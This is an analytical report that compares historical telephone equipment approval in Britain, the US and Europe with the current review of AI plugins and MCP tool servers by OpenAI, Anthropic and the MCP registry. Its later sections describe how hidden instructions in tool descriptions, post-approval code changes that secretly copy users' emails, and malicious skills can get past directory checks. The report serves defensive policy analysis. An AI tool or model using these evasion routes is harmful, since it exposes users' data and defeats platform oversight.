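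ISPreview's *Calling for Clarity on Openreach’s Broadband Modem Conformance Testing* (2017) describes the effects of an untested combination of modem and firmware on the network. Openreach, the part of BT that runs the lines, found that some of its street cabinets were sending badly formatted data to the system that manages line performance. The system could not interpret the data for any line on those cabinets, including the lines of neighbours with approved modems. Openreach warned that it would disconnect customers it found using one of the unapproved devices, but it did not name the model and kept its up-to-date list of approved devices private, so owners could not easily find out whether the warning applied to them. New firmware was one possible remedy, but many people never update their routers.

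The 2017 fault harmed the network only with a particular software version, so an approval that named only the modem's model could have missed it. An AI platform could ask a tool server for its version before every call, much as BT interrogated routers. But the supplier controls the reply, and could secretly change the code while still sending the old version number.

### Waiting for approval

At a computer show in 1984, Miracle Technology exhibited a new version of the WS2000, a £184 modem that software could control. Worlock, in *Approval Holds Up Modems*, reported that the company expected approval "any day now" and that connecting the modem to the telephone system was illegal until then. OEL, whose cheap modems had started a boom the year before, was showing a £175 model but not taking orders. Gemini, meanwhile, sold the GM870 with its red triangle.

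According to a minister's answers in Hansard (1993), approval of a standard modem that needed no alteration took six to eight weeks from the day the laboratory accepted the sample. BABT expected to spend two of those weeks evaluating the results and paperwork. A typical single-line product took eight to 12 weeks. The time depended on the equipment's complexity and whether it passed first time, and the shortest on record was three weeks. These official figures exclude the supplier's work before submitting a sample.

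A wait of eight to 12 weeks is tolerable for a telephone that will stay in the shops for years. If a supplier had to wait that long before each release, it could make only about four to six releases a year. That would have been enough for IBM's updates of 1996, but not for an AI tool that changes every day.

Many importers did not bother with approval. *Crossed lines in the single market* (Pritchard, 1995), an article in *The Independent*, reported that the cheapest equipment was likely to be unapproved, and that most of it came unofficially from North America. Most unapproved products worked perfectly well in Britain, though some, such as cordless telephones, did not. The Department of Trade and Industry believed that much of this equipment would pass the tests if importers submitted it, but that approval was often not worth the trouble for products with low profit margins, such as modems.

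Nobody had tested that belief, and nearly all products had needed retesting in the interim scheme of the early 1980s, though designs may have improved since then. Pritchard's observation that most imports worked is also weak evidence that they were harmless, because a modem that sends too strong a signal may work very well for its owner while causing crosstalk on the neighbours' lines.

### Selling an unapproved modem and connecting one

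The 80-Bus News reviewer correctly told readers that selling an unapproved modem was legal. The reviewer also said that using one was a matter for the buyer's conscience, but connecting one to the public network was an offence.

The *Telecommunication Apparatus (Marking and Labelling) Order 1982* applied to listed types of equipment that could be connected to BT's network, so a shop could not avoid it by claiming that a modem was for some other purpose. An unapproved modem with the required red triangle complied. The *Telecommunications Act 1984* continued this approach, and its sections on marking and advertising did not prohibit the sale of unapproved equipment that was correctly marked. A publisher also committed an offence if an advertisement lacked information that an advertising order required, but had a defence if it had accepted the advertisement in the ordinary course of business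 and had no reason to suspect a breach.

Section 5 of the same Act, which dealt with connection, applied to anyone who ran a telecommunication system. A customer's own telephones and wiring counted as a small system, which the customer ran under a general licence. Butcher explained in Hansard that such licences required the equipment to be approved, so a customer who plugged in an unapproved modem committed an offence. Anyone else whose act or default had caused the breach was also guilty, which might have covered a dealer who lied about a modem's approval. Bancroft reported that BT, the Department of Trade and Industry or a local trading standards officer could prosecute.

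Enforcement was light. In January 1983 Butcher knew of no prosecutions under the marking order. The Department of Industry had written to ten retailers and five publishers reminding them of their obligations, and its first priority was to teach buyers what the marks meant (Hansard (1983)). In May 1985 Butcher knew of no prosecutions for connecting unapproved equipment either. The 80-Bus News reviewer thought that the authorities would not want the courts tied up with petty cases, and that a modem that caused no trouble would attract no attention. Ten years later Pritchard still considered the chance of prosecution slim.

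The rules were hard to enforce partly because the main prohibition was on connecting unapproved equipment. People connected modems in private homes, where BT could see very little, though an inspector could visit the shops and advertisers that sold them. Prohibiting connection was still logical, because equipment harms the network only once somebody connects it. An AI platform is better placed to enforce such a rule, since every connection passes through its own software and it can refuse one before any harm is done.

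British law became stricter for equipment that came under new European rules. *The Telecommunications Terminal Equipment Regulations 1992* (1992) made it an offence to supply non-compliant equipment as well as to connect it. Officers could seize the equipment, and the Secretary of State could order a network operator to disconnect it. If equipment failed to comply some time after its sale, a court could infer that it had not complied when sold, unless the failure seemed to have a later cause. This inference is sensible for a telephone, whose circuit changes little, but the seller of a software-driven modem could reply that the owner had since installed a new program.

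The ban on supply seems not to have covered ordinary modems. In March 1994 an MP asked about "legal anomalies" in the import and sale of unapproved modems. The minister replied that the government was reviewing the sale of modems that could connect to the network but were not approved to do so, and was seeking a solution with other European countries (Hansard (1994)). From the start of 1995, *The Telecommunications Terminal Equipment (Amendment and Extension) Regulations 1994* (1994) replaced the British labelling orders with European rules for equipment that could connect to the network but was not intended to. According to Panasonic's guide of 2000, people in Britain could still buy unapproved equipment but could not legally connect it.

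### Changes that suppliers certified themselves

Manufacturers often change a product after approval, for example by using a different supplier's capacitor or correcting a firmware error. If every change had meant another eight to 12 weeks of waiting, the approval process would have discouraged them from fixing faults.

Under a compromise in place by April 1994, BABT required further testing only if a change "prejudiced" the product's compliance with the standards. For most changes, it let suppliers certify the product themselves, at their own convenience, provided that they kept renewing the approval. The stated aim was to avoid delay (Hansard (1994)).

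An outside body therefore examined the original product but relied on the supplier's word for most later changes. This was reasonable for telephones, because a manufacturer's engineers usually know whether a new capacitor affects the line, and a manufacturer that certified a bad change could lose an approval it had paid for. The regime was weakest at deciding which changes needed a test. A new case colour did not need one, but a new version of a modem's dialling software might be a trivial correction or might alter how often the modem redialled. Somebody had to decide which it was before any laboratory examined the software, and the supplier had an interest in calling the change minor.

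The same compromise would be riskier for AI tools. A one-sentence change to a tool's description looks minor but can redirect the model. A dishonest supplier could also submit a harmless tool for the first examination and later add the harmful part as a change it certified itself.

### From working properly to doing no harm

BABT had approved one simple telephone by November 1983. According to Pritchard, 14,000 devices received a green approval sticker between 1981 and April 1995, or roughly a thousand a year. Prices of approved equipment, especially modems, fell in the last few years of that period. Type approval evidently did not prevent a large market from developing, but these figures don't show how many products it kept out.

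Until 1995 the green circle covered both safety and function. A buyer could expect an approved telephone to work, which was more protection than the buyer of a computer had. That year the government began to drop the functional tests. The new rules concentrated on the safety of users and of the network, and applied first to modems and other equipment that did not carry speech, such as fax machines. A modem that was safe but kept losing its connection could now get approval. The government wanted to bring British rules closer to the European ones and to make approval worthwhile for importers who had been avoiding it. By 2000, Panasonic's guide described functional testing as no longer part of approval.

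Manufacturers liked the prospect of quicker approval. Tony Sellers, managing director of the British modem maker Andest, told Pritchard that the reforms would help "an awful lot" in getting products to market. Nigel Richards of Panasonic UK agreed that life should become simpler, because approval took a lot of money and engineering time. But Richards, like many others in the industry, doubted that buyers would clearly benefit. Richards said that a telephone was not like a can of baked beans, and that by the time customers found out it did not work, it would be too late. Panasonic intended to keep testing as thoroughly as before.

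Richards had a commercial reason to say so, since an established brand gains when buyers worry about cheap rivals. But retailers acted on the same worry. BABT still offered the old tests to manufacturers who wanted them, and several chains, including Dixons, would stock only products that had passed. Shoppers now faced three grades of equipment: unapproved, approved as safe, and approved as safe and working.

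The narrower test left the quality of a telephone to its buyer, who could return a bad one, and protected engineers and neighbours, who had no say in the purchase. Quality and harm to others are harder to separate in an AI tool. If a currency tool shows a user an out-of-date exchange rate on a screen, it has merely worked badly. But if an agent uses that rate to invoice 200 customers, the error harms people who never chose the tool. A platform that wanted to test only for harm to others would first need to know how the agent would use the answer.

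## The United States and Europe: registration and manufacturers' own declarations

In 1995 Britain began to limit approval to safety and harm to the network, leaving buyers to judge whether a telephone worked well. The United States had set the same limit two decades earlier. In 2001 it let manufacturers declare for themselves that their telephones would not harm the network, a year after European countries made a similar change.

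### The Carterfone decision

In the 1960s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its Bell System provided most American telephone service. They banned customers from attaching any device that a telephone company had not supplied. The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the national regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Thomas Carter, an inventor in Dallas, sold a product that fell under the ban even though it had no wired connection to the network. The Carterfone connected telephone callers to people using two-way radios. An operator put the handset of an ordinary telephone in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Carter's company made about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. Telephone companies warned customers that they faced penalties for using one, which could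 include losing their service. Carter brought an antitrust case, and the court left it to the FCC to decide whether the tariff was lawful.

Writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Commissioner Johnson (1968) held that the ban was unreasonable because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and discriminatory because telephone companies allowed their own connecting equipment. Johnson relied on a 1956 court ruling about the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece. The court had said customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

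AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. It also feared that outside suppliers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson answered that nobody had shown why harmless connections would stop AT&T from doing its job, and that a telephone system, like a space probe, did not need a single supplier. Telephone companies could still improve the network and revise their standards to match. An owner whose device no longer met the standards would have to get it rebuilt or stop using it.

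The examiner who first heard the evidence had wanted to allow the Carterfone but keep the general ban, for fear that other devices might cause harm. Johnson found that nobody had shown a substantial risk, and struck out the whole ban. The decision, which some writers on AI policy now cite, moved the burden of proof to the telephone companies. They could exclude devices that caused actual harm and set reasonable standards, but they could not presume that a device was harmful because someone else had made it. The decision set no standards itself, and AT&T got the first chance to propose them.

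### Protective devices between the customer and the line

Under AT&T's new tariffs, customers could attach outside equipment only through a connecting device that the telephone company supplied. The company also had to supply the unit that sent dialling and other control signals. The FCC let the tariffs take effect, although Johnson dissented from its order, *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968). Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again presuming harm, because customers could not use their own signalling units, even harmless ones.

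AT&T did have real hazards to guard against, which an expert panel examined in the National Academies' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*. Repair staff worked bare-handed among hundreds of live wires, and a faulty device could put the 110-volt mains supply on a line without tripping the line's protectors. Computers added a different problem, because people sending data can reduce their own errors by turning up the power, and this harms other customers. People making voice calls gain nothing from an unusually strong signal. The panel found no limiters or filters in the network to correct such signals.

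The protective devices put safeguards at the boundary, so the telephone company did not have to test the product or trust its maker. Enclawed's closed list of permitted tools works on the same principle, but it blocks only calls to unlisted tools, whereas a voltage limiter stops excessive voltage whatever its cause.

Customers paid for the devices in addition to their equipment. Nearly 100 kinds existed by 1974, and 1.16 million devices were in use by July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

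The same history describes a 1974 dispute over an answering machine that Phonemate wanted to sell without a protective device. The FCC assumed that the machine could not harm a telephone network because it ran on four batteries, but a design fault meant that it could in some circumstances. AT&T eventually agreed to supply protective circuitry, and Phonemate agreed to build it into every machine.

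Regulators disagreed about whether customers' own equipment caused harm. In April 1973 state regulators, who had studied 1,523 cases of trouble, concluded that it had damaged the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reported no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own (History of Computer Communications gives both findings). The tariffs required protective devices at the time, so the comparison does not show that direct connection would have been equally safe.

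### Part 68 and its four harms

In 1975 the FCC decided to let customers connect equipment directly if the manufacturer had registered it. The rules, Part 68, set technical limits, and manufacturers sent the FCC evidence that each model met them. Telephone companies had to register their own equipment too, whereas BT was still approving some of its own products in 1983. Manufacturers who found registration too burdensome could keep selling equipment for use with a protective device.

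State regulators and telephone companies challenged the scheme, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). One judge dissented, arguing that the FCC had not properly investigated whether households would pay more for telephone service. The majority pointed out that the companies, by their own account, supplied the protective devices at cost and so would lose no net revenue by giving them up.

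Part 68 protects the network only against the harms it lists. The wording in the table comes from the current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, and most of the explanations come from the National Academies panel.

| Harm in the legal definition | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| "Electrical hazards to the personnel of providers of wireline telecommunications" | A faulty power supply puts mains voltage on a wire that an engineer touches |
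| "damage to the equipment of providers of wireline telecommunications" | Excessive voltage burns out equipment in the exchange; the panel thought this a minor risk, because it would affect only the equipment serving that line |
| "malfunction of the billing equipment of providers of wireline telecommunications" | A tone near 2,600 hertz imitates the network's own control signals, and the company charges wrongly for the call |
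| "degradation of service to persons other than the user" | Excessive power, or equipment that upsets the electrical balance of the line, causes noise or crosstalk on other people's calls |

The last harm also does not cover the person at the other end of the user's call, so a telephone can make both people sound terrible without breaking the rule. The FCC requires telephones to have volume control and work with hearing aids, but otherwise leaves their quality to consumer law and the market.

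### From registration to self-declaration

By 2000 registration took only about four weeks on average, but the manufacturer Thomson estimated that the delay cost the industry $100 million a year, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000). With 3,000 new products a year, that is about $33,000 per product. Thomson had an interest in a high figure, but others also named delay as the scheme's main fault.

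The technical limits were also slow to change. Each amendment required a formal rulemaking, so the FCC had to grant waivers for early ADSL broadband modems.

In 1999 the FCC asked whether it could abolish the limits. Manufacturers and telephone companies told it unanimously that the network still needed the limits. The Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel explained that the market would not be enough, because harmful equipment harms everyone who uses the network and its manufacturer therefore has too little incentive to prevent the harm. Telephone companies added that they would struggle to get harmful equipment disconnected without the force of law (FCC).

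The FCC therefore kept its prohibition on harm but stopped writing the technical details. Its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. Accredited standards organisations now write the limits, and an industry body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, publishes them. The FCC presumes that the published limits are valid, but anyone who objects can eventually appeal to it for a fresh decision. In 2002 the FCC refused to accept standards from a procedure that guaranteed broad participation only once a draft existed, because it wanted interested parties to have a voice from the start.

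Manufacturers can now choose between certification and self-declaration. For certification, a private body normally tests one sample of a model, and must later retest a few of the product types it has certified. For self-declaration, the manufacturer tests the product in its own laboratory or hires another laboratory to do so. It then signs a statement identifying the product, the standards it meets, and the name and position of the person signing. The statement goes in the box with the telephone, and a copy goes to the Administrative Council. The manufacturer must keep its test records for ten years after production ends, according to the FCC's *Order on Reconsideration in CC Docket No. 99-216* (2002).

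The telephone companies BellSouth and Verizon objected, as did a group of testing laboratories that stood to lose business. At a minimum, they wanted manufacturers to use accredited laboratories. The laboratories reported that between 22 and 50 per cent of products failed the volume control test the first time. The FCC answered that manufacturers had to correct such failures before sale, and that unaccredited laboratories had long tested telephones with few documented problems. A manufacturer that relied in good faith on a bad laboratory would still be liable.

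That answer is only partly convincing. Manufacturers can correct only the faults that their tests reveal, and the unaccredited laboratories had built up their record while the FCC was still reviewing applications. But the failure figures came from unnamed laboratories, and poor volume control does not harm the network.

### Europe's two directives

Each country in the European Community had its own approval system, so a manufacturer could need 12 approvals to sell in all 12 countries. Directive 91/263/EEC, adopted in April 1991, set common requirements for the safety of users and network staff, protection of the network, and the ability to set up, hold and end calls properly. Once the Community had agreed a technical regulation for a type of equipment, a recognised body in one country could examine a sample, and its approval was valid in all 12. The manufacturer also had to accept checks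 on production. Alternatively, it could declare conformity itself if a recognised body had approved its quality system and continued to inspect it.

CTR 21, the regulation for equipment such as modems but not ordinary voice telephones, arrived only in 1998 because analogue telephone networks differed so much between countries. This delay probably explains why Britain's 1992 ban on supplying non-compliant equipment seems not to have applied to ordinary modems.

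Directive 1999/5/EC, which applied from April 2000, ended prior approval for wired telephones. The manufacturer tested the product, compiled a technical file, signed a declaration and attached the CE mark. National authorities checked goods already on sale and could order their withdrawal. Equipment was no longer automatically required to avoid harming the network, though the European Commission could impose that requirement on particular kinds.

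The directive also required network operators to publish accurate specifications of their interfaces before offering services through them, so that manufacturers could design and test equipment without asking a competitor for help. Operators could not refuse compliant equipment on technical grounds. If a telephone damaged the network despite its manufacturer's declaration, the national authority could let the operator disconnect it. In an emergency the operator could disconnect it at once, as long as it promptly offered the customer a free alternative.

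European rules changed again in 2016, when a new directive kept specific rules for radio equipment and left wired telephones to general product law. Britain has kept that arrangement since leaving the European Union. Wired telephones must meet the Electromagnetic Compatibility Regulations 2016, and those that operate at or above 50 volts AC or 75 volts DC must also meet the Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016. General product safety law covers wired telephones below those voltages, and the Radio Equipment Regulations 2017 cover cordless telephones. The manufacturer of an ordinary wired telephone vouches that it complies, and nobody else has to approve it for connection.

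### Cost, speed and finding faults

| Route | Who decides before sale | Delay or cost | How faults come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| British approval (1993) | BABT, using laboratory tests | Typically 8 to 12 weeks, plus test fees | Mostly in the laboratory, later through factory checks |
| American protective device (from 1969) | Nobody judges the product | Customer pays for the device | The device limits the harm, so some faults may go unnoticed |
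| American registration (2000) | FCC, using the manufacturer's evidence | About 4 weeks, plus testing | In testing, later through complaints |
| American self-declaration (from 2001) | Manufacturer | Testing, but no wait for approval | In the manufacturer's tests, later through complaints or trouble on the network |
| European self-declaration (from 2000) | Manufacturer | Testing and a technical file, but no wait for approval | In the manufacturer's tests, later through official checks on goods on sale |

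Self-declaration mainly saves manufacturers the wait for approval rather than the cost of testing. But thousands of people may have bought a product before a customer, an inspector or a telephone company finds a fault that the manufacturer missed.

The FCC predicted in 2001 that self-declaration would not measurably increase harm to the network. It repeated the prediction in its 2002 order, less than a year after manufacturers could start filing declarations, which was too soon to test it. Neither document gives the number of harmful incidents before and after the change, so they cannot show whether harm rose. The laboratories' group cited a German auditor who had found many non-compliant products among electrical goods sold under European declarations (FCC). But those goods were not telephones, and non-compliant products do not necessarily cause harm.

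The indirect evidence on whether self-declared equipment caused harm is mixed. Part 68 still allowed self-declaration in June 2026. Telephone companies would have had good reason to complain if declared equipment had caused widespread trouble, so the rule's survival is weak evidence that it did not. In Britain, however, the modem fault that Openreach found in 2017 came years after prior approval had ended. One fault is little evidence of the overall rate of harm, but BT ran its own tests on modems, so it evidently wanted more than the manufacturer's assurance.

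### Why self-declaration suited telephones

A telephone manufacturer had to rule out only a few kinds of harm, and could measure most of them. For example, under the tariffs that the National Academies panel examined, a signal reaching the exchange could not average more than about 0.06 milliwatts over any three seconds. A manufacturer, a rival and an inspector with suitable meters should all get the same reading, so a false declaration was fairly easy to expose. The FCC required accredited laboratories only where tests were complex enough to go wrong, and it did not think telephone tests were that complex. By contrast, no measurement at the connection can confirm that an email tool keeps its users' messages private.

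Someone must also be legally responsible for a declaration. An American telephone's label identifies the party responsible for its compliance, which is not necessarily the factory that made it. A foreign supplier that makes its own declaration must have an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. Anyone who modifies the equipment without the responsible party's authority takes over that responsibility. If the FCC revokes an approval, nobody can get that product authorised again for six months (Code of Federal Regulations). The rule on modifications would be useful for AI tools, which can change owners and be rewritten, but only if the platform knew each supplier's legal identity.

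The network had no filters against bad signals when the panel examined it, and in 1999 Ameritech and Lucent told the FCC that new technology was making protection more necessary. The preamble to Directive 1999/5/EC called on manufacturers to build equipment that did not harm networks in normal use, and on operators to build networks that did not force manufacturers to take disproportionate precautions.

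Part 68 also allows telephone companies to cut off a line that is causing trouble, without notice when necessary, provided that they promptly tell the customer and offer a chance to correct the fault. For most faults, disconnection ended the harm. An AI platform can disconnect a tool just as quickly, but it cannot recover messages that the tool has already copied.

The uniformity of the telephone network also mattered. In 1998 the FCC chose a different approach for cable television boxes. It explained that telephone standards had developed on what was effectively one national network, whereas cable networks had "substantially different designs" (FCC). AI platforms that share MCP still run different models, so a supplier's test on one platform may be weak evidence of how its plugin will work on another.

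## AI plugin directories: who approves tools today and what they check

A supplier that wants people to find its AI tool inside ChatGPT or Claude applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, which writes the rules, examines the tool and decides whether to approve it. There is no independent board like BABT to send the tool to. These arrangements are new. OpenAI began accepting submissions for ChatGPT on 17 December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

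The market is already large. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools for AI agents that suppliers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Two-thirds of them were for software development. Tools that change something, for example by sending a message or deleting a file, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over that period, so a bad tool can now do more damage. The paper also cites a security vendor's figures for nearly 10,000 developer environments, where about half the developers had installed at least one MCP server. The share among all users is probably lower, since developers tend to adopt such tools earlier than other people.

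Platform directories list far fewer components. The website DirJournal counted 369 connectors (Anthropic's word for listed tool servers) in Claude's directory on 19 June 2026, up from the "50-plus" that the press reported in early March. One connector can contain many tools, so the 369 isn't directly comparable with the 177,436.

The table compares three directories. The first serves ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes its procedure. The second is Anthropic's, and the third is the Model Context Protocol project's official registry.

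| Directory | Who may publish | Checks before listing | After a change | Removal and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People and companies whose identity OpenAI has verified | Automated scans, then a review team | Daily scans of the server's tools; a new package needs its own checks and review | OpenAI may remove plugins that break its rules; suppliers can appeal against rejections and scan findings |
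| Anthropic | Anyone with a paid Claude plan; on team plans, an owner of the account | Automated scan for all, functional test for some | Suppliers can change a server's tools without resubmitting; new plugin versions go through a scan | Anthropic may remove any listing for any reason; suppliers can email the review team |
| Model Context Protocol registry | Anyone who controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name | Proof of that control, but no security scan | No security scan | Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers; suppliers can appeal on GitHub |

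Microsoft certifies MCP servers through the programme it already used for connectors to its business software. The supplier, who must be a verified publisher, packages the server as a connector that meets Microsoft's marketplace policies and technical standards (Microsoft). In the wider connector programme, a verified publisher owns the service behind the connector, as Adobe does with Adobe Sign. That programme also accepts independent publishers, such as members of the public who build connectors for other people's services (Microsoft), but the rule for MCP servers seems to exclude them.

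### What reviewers can test

To submit an email search tool to OpenAI, a supplier proves its identity and uploads a package. To connect its server, it publishes a code on the server's web domain to prove that it controls the domain. OpenAI's software scans the package and the list of tools. The supplier also provides a test account filled with sample data, a video and eight test cases. Five cases show the plugin doing its job, such as finding messages about a product launch, and three are requests that it should not carry out. For a plugin that searches notes, OpenAI's examples of such requests include transferring $100 and deleting all the user's notes.

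The supplier writes these cases, prepares the account and runs every test before submitting. The cases therefore show that the plugin works in situations its supplier thought of. An email tool could pass all eight while also sending copies of the messages to its supplier, because the copying would happen on computers that OpenAI's reviewers cannot see.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid tools from having hidden side effects or collecting more data than they need. These rules give OpenAI grounds to remove a plugin found to be secretly copying data, but they don't help reviewers detect the copying.

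Reviewers can better judge the text that a model reads, because they have all of it. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions, or instructions for Claude to call software the user didn't ask for. It also rejects any tool that can both read and change data, such as a catch-all named "api_request". Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one, which works only if no tool does both. OpenAI similarly bars general-purpose tools that can carry out operations the supplier has not listed individually for review.

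Both companies also require annotations that are only hints in MCP. OpenAI requires suppliers to state whether each tool only reads data, whether it can destroy anything, and whether it deals with open-ended destinations such as the public web. A directory can refuse or remove a tool with a false annotation. This makes the annotations more like a manufacturer's declaration, although the worst penalty under the directory's rules is removal from the directory.

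Anthropic relies on the supplier's word for much of the rest. The supplier confirms that it has run every tool and makes seven policy acknowledgments, on subjects including financial transactions and prompt injection (planting instructions for the model in text it reads) (Anthropic). After an automatic scan, the connector normally goes into the directory with a Community label. Anthropic may then choose connectors that look highly useful and give them a slower review, in which people test whether each tool works. Suppliers cannot apply for this review. Favoring useful connectors makes sense if those are the ones many people will use, but a connector with few users and access to their bank records might never be reviewed this way.

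### Checking the supplier instead of the tool

The MCP registry checks only who is publishing. A server named "com.example/server" must come from whoever controls example.com, so a stranger cannot publish under a bank's domain, but can still register another domain and publish a harmful server there. The registry leaves security checks to the package libraries that store the code and the marketplaces that copy its entries (Model Context Protocol). If a server runs on its supplier's own computers, there may be no package for a library to scan, in which case the server goes unchecked unless a marketplace checks it.

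In their moderation policy, the registry's maintainers advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and say they will not remove a server for being buggy or having security vulnerabilities (Model Context Protocol). They intended the registry to supply data to marketplaces, not to serve the public directly. But buyers may take the word "official" to mean that the servers have been vetted. Vaquill AI, which sells legal software, found 65 servers when it searched the registry for "legal" on 12 October 2026, and warned that nobody had vetted them.

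The first official MCP certificate does not fill the gap either, because it certifies people, not tool servers.

Some customers do their own checking. In Microsoft's system, a company's administrators approve agents built by its staff before colleagues can install them, and can block or remove them (Microsoft). Agents built with one of Microsoft's simpler tools came under a similar procedure in mid-May 2026, and each update needs new approval, according to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* (2026). Dartmouth, an American university, reviews each Claude connector as a new route for data to leave its systems. After approval, other users can install the connector without another review unless its scope changes.

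An administrator knows things that a platform's operator does not, such as which mailboxes contain medical records. But few organisations can examine a supplier's code, and if a thousand of them review the same connector, they repeat much of the work. Britain avoided that repetition by having one body approve each model of telephone for everyone.

### What a label promises

In Claude's directory, a checkmark marks a connector as Verified, which means that Anthropic has tested its tools for quality and compatibility and that the connector met the directory's policy when Anthropic reviewed it. Anthropic says this "isn't a security audit". That is a narrower claim than in an earlier version of its *Connector verification*, which described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security".

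From 1995 Britain's green circle gradually came to cover safety but not function. Anthropic's checkmark has moved the other way and now mainly indicates that the connector works. Reviewers can observe whether a connector works, but a user who sees a checkmark beside an email tool may well assume that the tool is safe.

The label also makes little difference to what a connector can do. Before a user adds a Community connector, Claude displays a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. The connector's tools then have the same access as any other connector's, except for some features that display web pages inside Claude.

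OpenAI calls its rules the minimum standard for staying in the directory. OpenAI displays the supplier's verified name, and suppliers may not imply that OpenAI made or endorsed their plugins (OpenAI). The MCP registry offers no warranty of any kind, and under its terms, users should evaluate each server for themselves (Model Context Protocol (2025)).

If a listed tool causes harm, its supplier must cover any resulting claims against Anthropic. BT obtained a similar indemnity from telephone suppliers under the 1981 interim scheme. Both indemnities protect the company that runs the system, and an injured user needs another basis for a claim.

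### Changes, removals and appeals

Suppliers can alter a listed tool far more easily than a telephone maker could alter a telephone. A supplier can add a tool to a listed Claude connector, or change what an existing one does, by updating its own server, without resubmitting anything (Anthropic). An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews but gives no timetable (Anthropic).

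By contrast, a reviewer must approve a supplier's edits to the connector's tagline or icon before they go live (Anthropic). Anthropic can hold back these edits because the listing is on its own website, but it can't hold back changes to the tool, which runs on the supplier's server.

OpenAI partly addresses changes made after approval by scanning each listed server daily and comparing its tools with the approved versions. If the scan flags a rewritten description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one, and a new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it (OpenAI). Harmless updates go live without a reviewer. The scan should catch a supplier that later hides an instruction to the model in a tool's description.

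However, OpenAI holds back metadata, meaning the names, descriptions and input formats that a server publishes. If a supplier changes only the code behind a tool, its metadata stays the same and the scan may not flag anything. The email tool postmark-mcp changed in this way when it began secretly copying its users' messages after an update.

Plugins that consist of files are easier to control. When a supplier releases a new version of a plugin in Claude's directory, Anthropic repeats the original validation and security scan. If the new version fails, the directory keeps distributing the previous one. The files don't change after Anthropic scans them, although a plugin can also point to a server that its supplier can change.

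Suppliers have few rights if a platform rejects or removes their software. Anthropic may remove software "at any time for any reason", without liability (Anthropic). OpenAI lets a supplier reply to a rejection email to ask for reconsideration, or appeal against a scan finding through the developer website, and automatic updates to the supplier's tools pause while the appeal is open. But OpenAI's own review team decides these appeals. An American manufacturer that objected to the industry's limits for telephones could eventually take its case to the FCC, a regulator that didn't sell telephones itself.

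When the maintainers of the MCP registry remove a server, they mark it as deleted but normally leave its entry readable, so that marketplaces can see the change and drop the server too (Model Context Protocol). A marketplace that ignores the mark may keep listing the server.

### Agent Plugins: one package for several platforms

Until August 2026, a supplier offering the same skill and tool server on several platforms had to package them differently for each. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August, replaces those packages with one. AWS, Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it, and Google joined as a maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code, but not Claude,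 as supporting the format at launch.

A plugin is a folder containing a file named plugin.json, which the platform opens first and which must state the format version and the plugin's name. The platform then looks for skills in the "skills" folder and for tool server details in mcp.json. If the plugin's name contains a capital letter, the platform must reject the whole plugin. If a server's entry points to a program outside the folder, the platform must skip that server but can load the rest (Agent Plugins).

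The specification's conformance checklist covers whether a platform finds and reads the files correctly, and its rules for plugins cover names, formats and locations. Neither includes a test of how a plugin behaves. The rule about staying inside the folder applies only to where the platform finds the plugin's files. The specification does not restrict what a program from the folder does once it is running, so a plugin that steals passwords can still conform fully.

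The format's designers deliberately left each platform to decide about permissions, publishers' identities, signatures and sandboxing (running a program where it can reach only limited resources), as *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains. Kirschner, one of the format's maintainers, gives innovation as one reason, because platforms can agree on packaging now without waiting to agree on everything else. Britain also brought its plug standard into force first, but by then it had already approved the standards for safety and behaviour and set a starting date for each.

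An AI plugin can move between platforms, but its approval doesn't move with it. A supplier can put OpenAI's eight test cases in plugin.json, in a section reserved for OpenAI. Under the specification, a platform that does not implement that section must ignore it, so another platform could load the same plugin without using the tests. The European directive of 1991, by contrast, made telephone approvals portable between countries.

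### ClawHub and the counts of malicious skills

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its directory of skills, ClawHub, let almost anyone publish. In February 2026 the security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 of them, about 12 per cent, were malicious.

A much larger study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a far lower rate. It collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent. At ClawHub's rate, it would have found about 11,700.

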